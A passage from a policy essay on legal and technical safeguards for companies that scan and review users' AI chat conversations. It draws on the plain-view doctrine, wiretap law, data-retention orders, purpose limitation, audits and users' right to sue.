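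American police follow a much looser rule when they search a house. If officers are lawfully looking for one thing and see another that is obviously evidence of a crime, the plain-view rule lets them seize it, even if they were hoping to find it. In *Horton v. California* (1990), an officer with a warrant to look for stolen property also hoped to find the robbers' weapons, and the Supreme Court let prosecutors use the weapons he found.

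A house puts some physical limits on the plain-view rule, because an officer looking for a rifle can't search a pillbox, but a conversation has no such limits. In *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* (2010), federal agents had a warrant for the drug-test records of ten baseball players and took a file that also held results for many others. An appeals court upheld orders to return the extra data, and some of its judges urged the government to give up the plain-view rule in such searches. Applied to AI conversations, the rule would catch more criminals than the other two approaches, but any flag for pathogen work would allow a search of everything else the user had written.

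American wiretap law suggests a compromise. Agents who are listening for one crime and overhear evidence of another generally need a judge's approval before they can use the recording in court. A judge's approval could also be required before evidence of other crimes found in chats is used, with an emergency exception for saving a life. That seems better than allowing every such use or none. Even someone who thinks the company was wrong to open the conversation can accept a warning to the flatmate, because staying silent afterwards wouldn't give the student his privacy back.

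### Which safeguards would hold

De Mello Barreto lists safeguards that a monitoring law might include, though he calls the list speculative and thinks some safeguards may prove unnecessary. Some can be built into software, while others depend on a company keeping its promises or a court enforcing them.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning only for fixed indicators | Software, and whoever writes its rules | Partly: companies have written rules but can change them |
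| No bulk transfer of unflagged chats | Law, or encryption where the company lacks the text | Partly: American law restricts disclosure, with exceptions |
| Deletion after a set period | Software, and a promise to run it | Partly: Anthropic's 30-day limit doesn't cover flagged chats |
| Warrants for government access | Law | Mostly, for government demands, but not for referrals |
| A bar on secondary use | Law or a promise | Not in the United States; Europe has a looser rule |
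| Independent audit | Law or a contract | No public example for the reading of chats |
| A right to sue | Law | Partly |

It is hard to guarantee that a scanner's indicators will stay fixed. Sharma and colleagues list adaptability as an advantage of their classifiers, since a company can cover a new threat by editing the rules in their constitution and retraining them. A company could use the same procedure to make them flag tax fraud. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its rules, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. This would show outsiders when the rules changed without revealing them to attackers. An auditor would still have to confirm that the company had trained the running scanner only on those rules.

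A ban on bulk transfer is strongest when the company has no readable text to hand over. OpenAI's staff can't read chats under its scheme for business customers, so an official who demanded all of them would have to go to each customer. The company does hold readable text from personal accounts, and only the law and its own policy prevent a bulk transfer.

A court can stop software from deleting chats on schedule. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted, because they might be evidence in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, and the order lasted for months. De Mello Barreto would take a narrower approach and let a warrant preserve particular records. Flagged conversations that a reviewer has cleared also need a deletion deadline, since the company no longer has a safety reason to keep them.

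A warrant requirement protects users when the government asks for their chats, but not when the company volunteers them. A legislature could also require a judge's approval for these voluntary referrals, except where waiting might result in a death. There would often be time for a judge to review pathogen cases, because laboratory work takes months.

European data-protection law already has a principle of purpose limitation, under which a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. But European countries can make exceptions for criminal investigations, so the principle is weaker than the ban de Mello Barreto describes. Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property, is weaker still. A ban would be easier to enforce if courts refused to hear evidence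 obtained in breach of it, because the police would then have little to gain from breaching it.

The Massachusetts bill would require an independent evaluation of each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. But an evaluator who looks only for dangers the company missed will tend to recommend more reading, so someone also has to check for conversations that reviewers shouldn't have opened. The American research policy shows how this might work, since its review body may audit up to 25% of scientists' declarations that their work isn't dangerous. A smaller sample would be enough for chats. If an auditor checked 500 of 10,000 reviews at random and found no improper ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all the reviews were improper. However, the audit would also mean that one more stranger reads 500 people's chats.

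American users can already sue for at least $1,000 if a company knowingly breaks the Stored Communications Act by disclosing their messages. But the act doesn't stop a company's staff from reading what is on its servers, and users can't sue over a review they never hear about. A company could tell users, perhaps six months later, that a reviewer had read their chats and cleared them. These notices would occasionally alert an attacker whom the reviewer had wrongly cleared, and they would upset some innocent people. But without such notice, the right to sue would mostly help users whose conversations had already become public.
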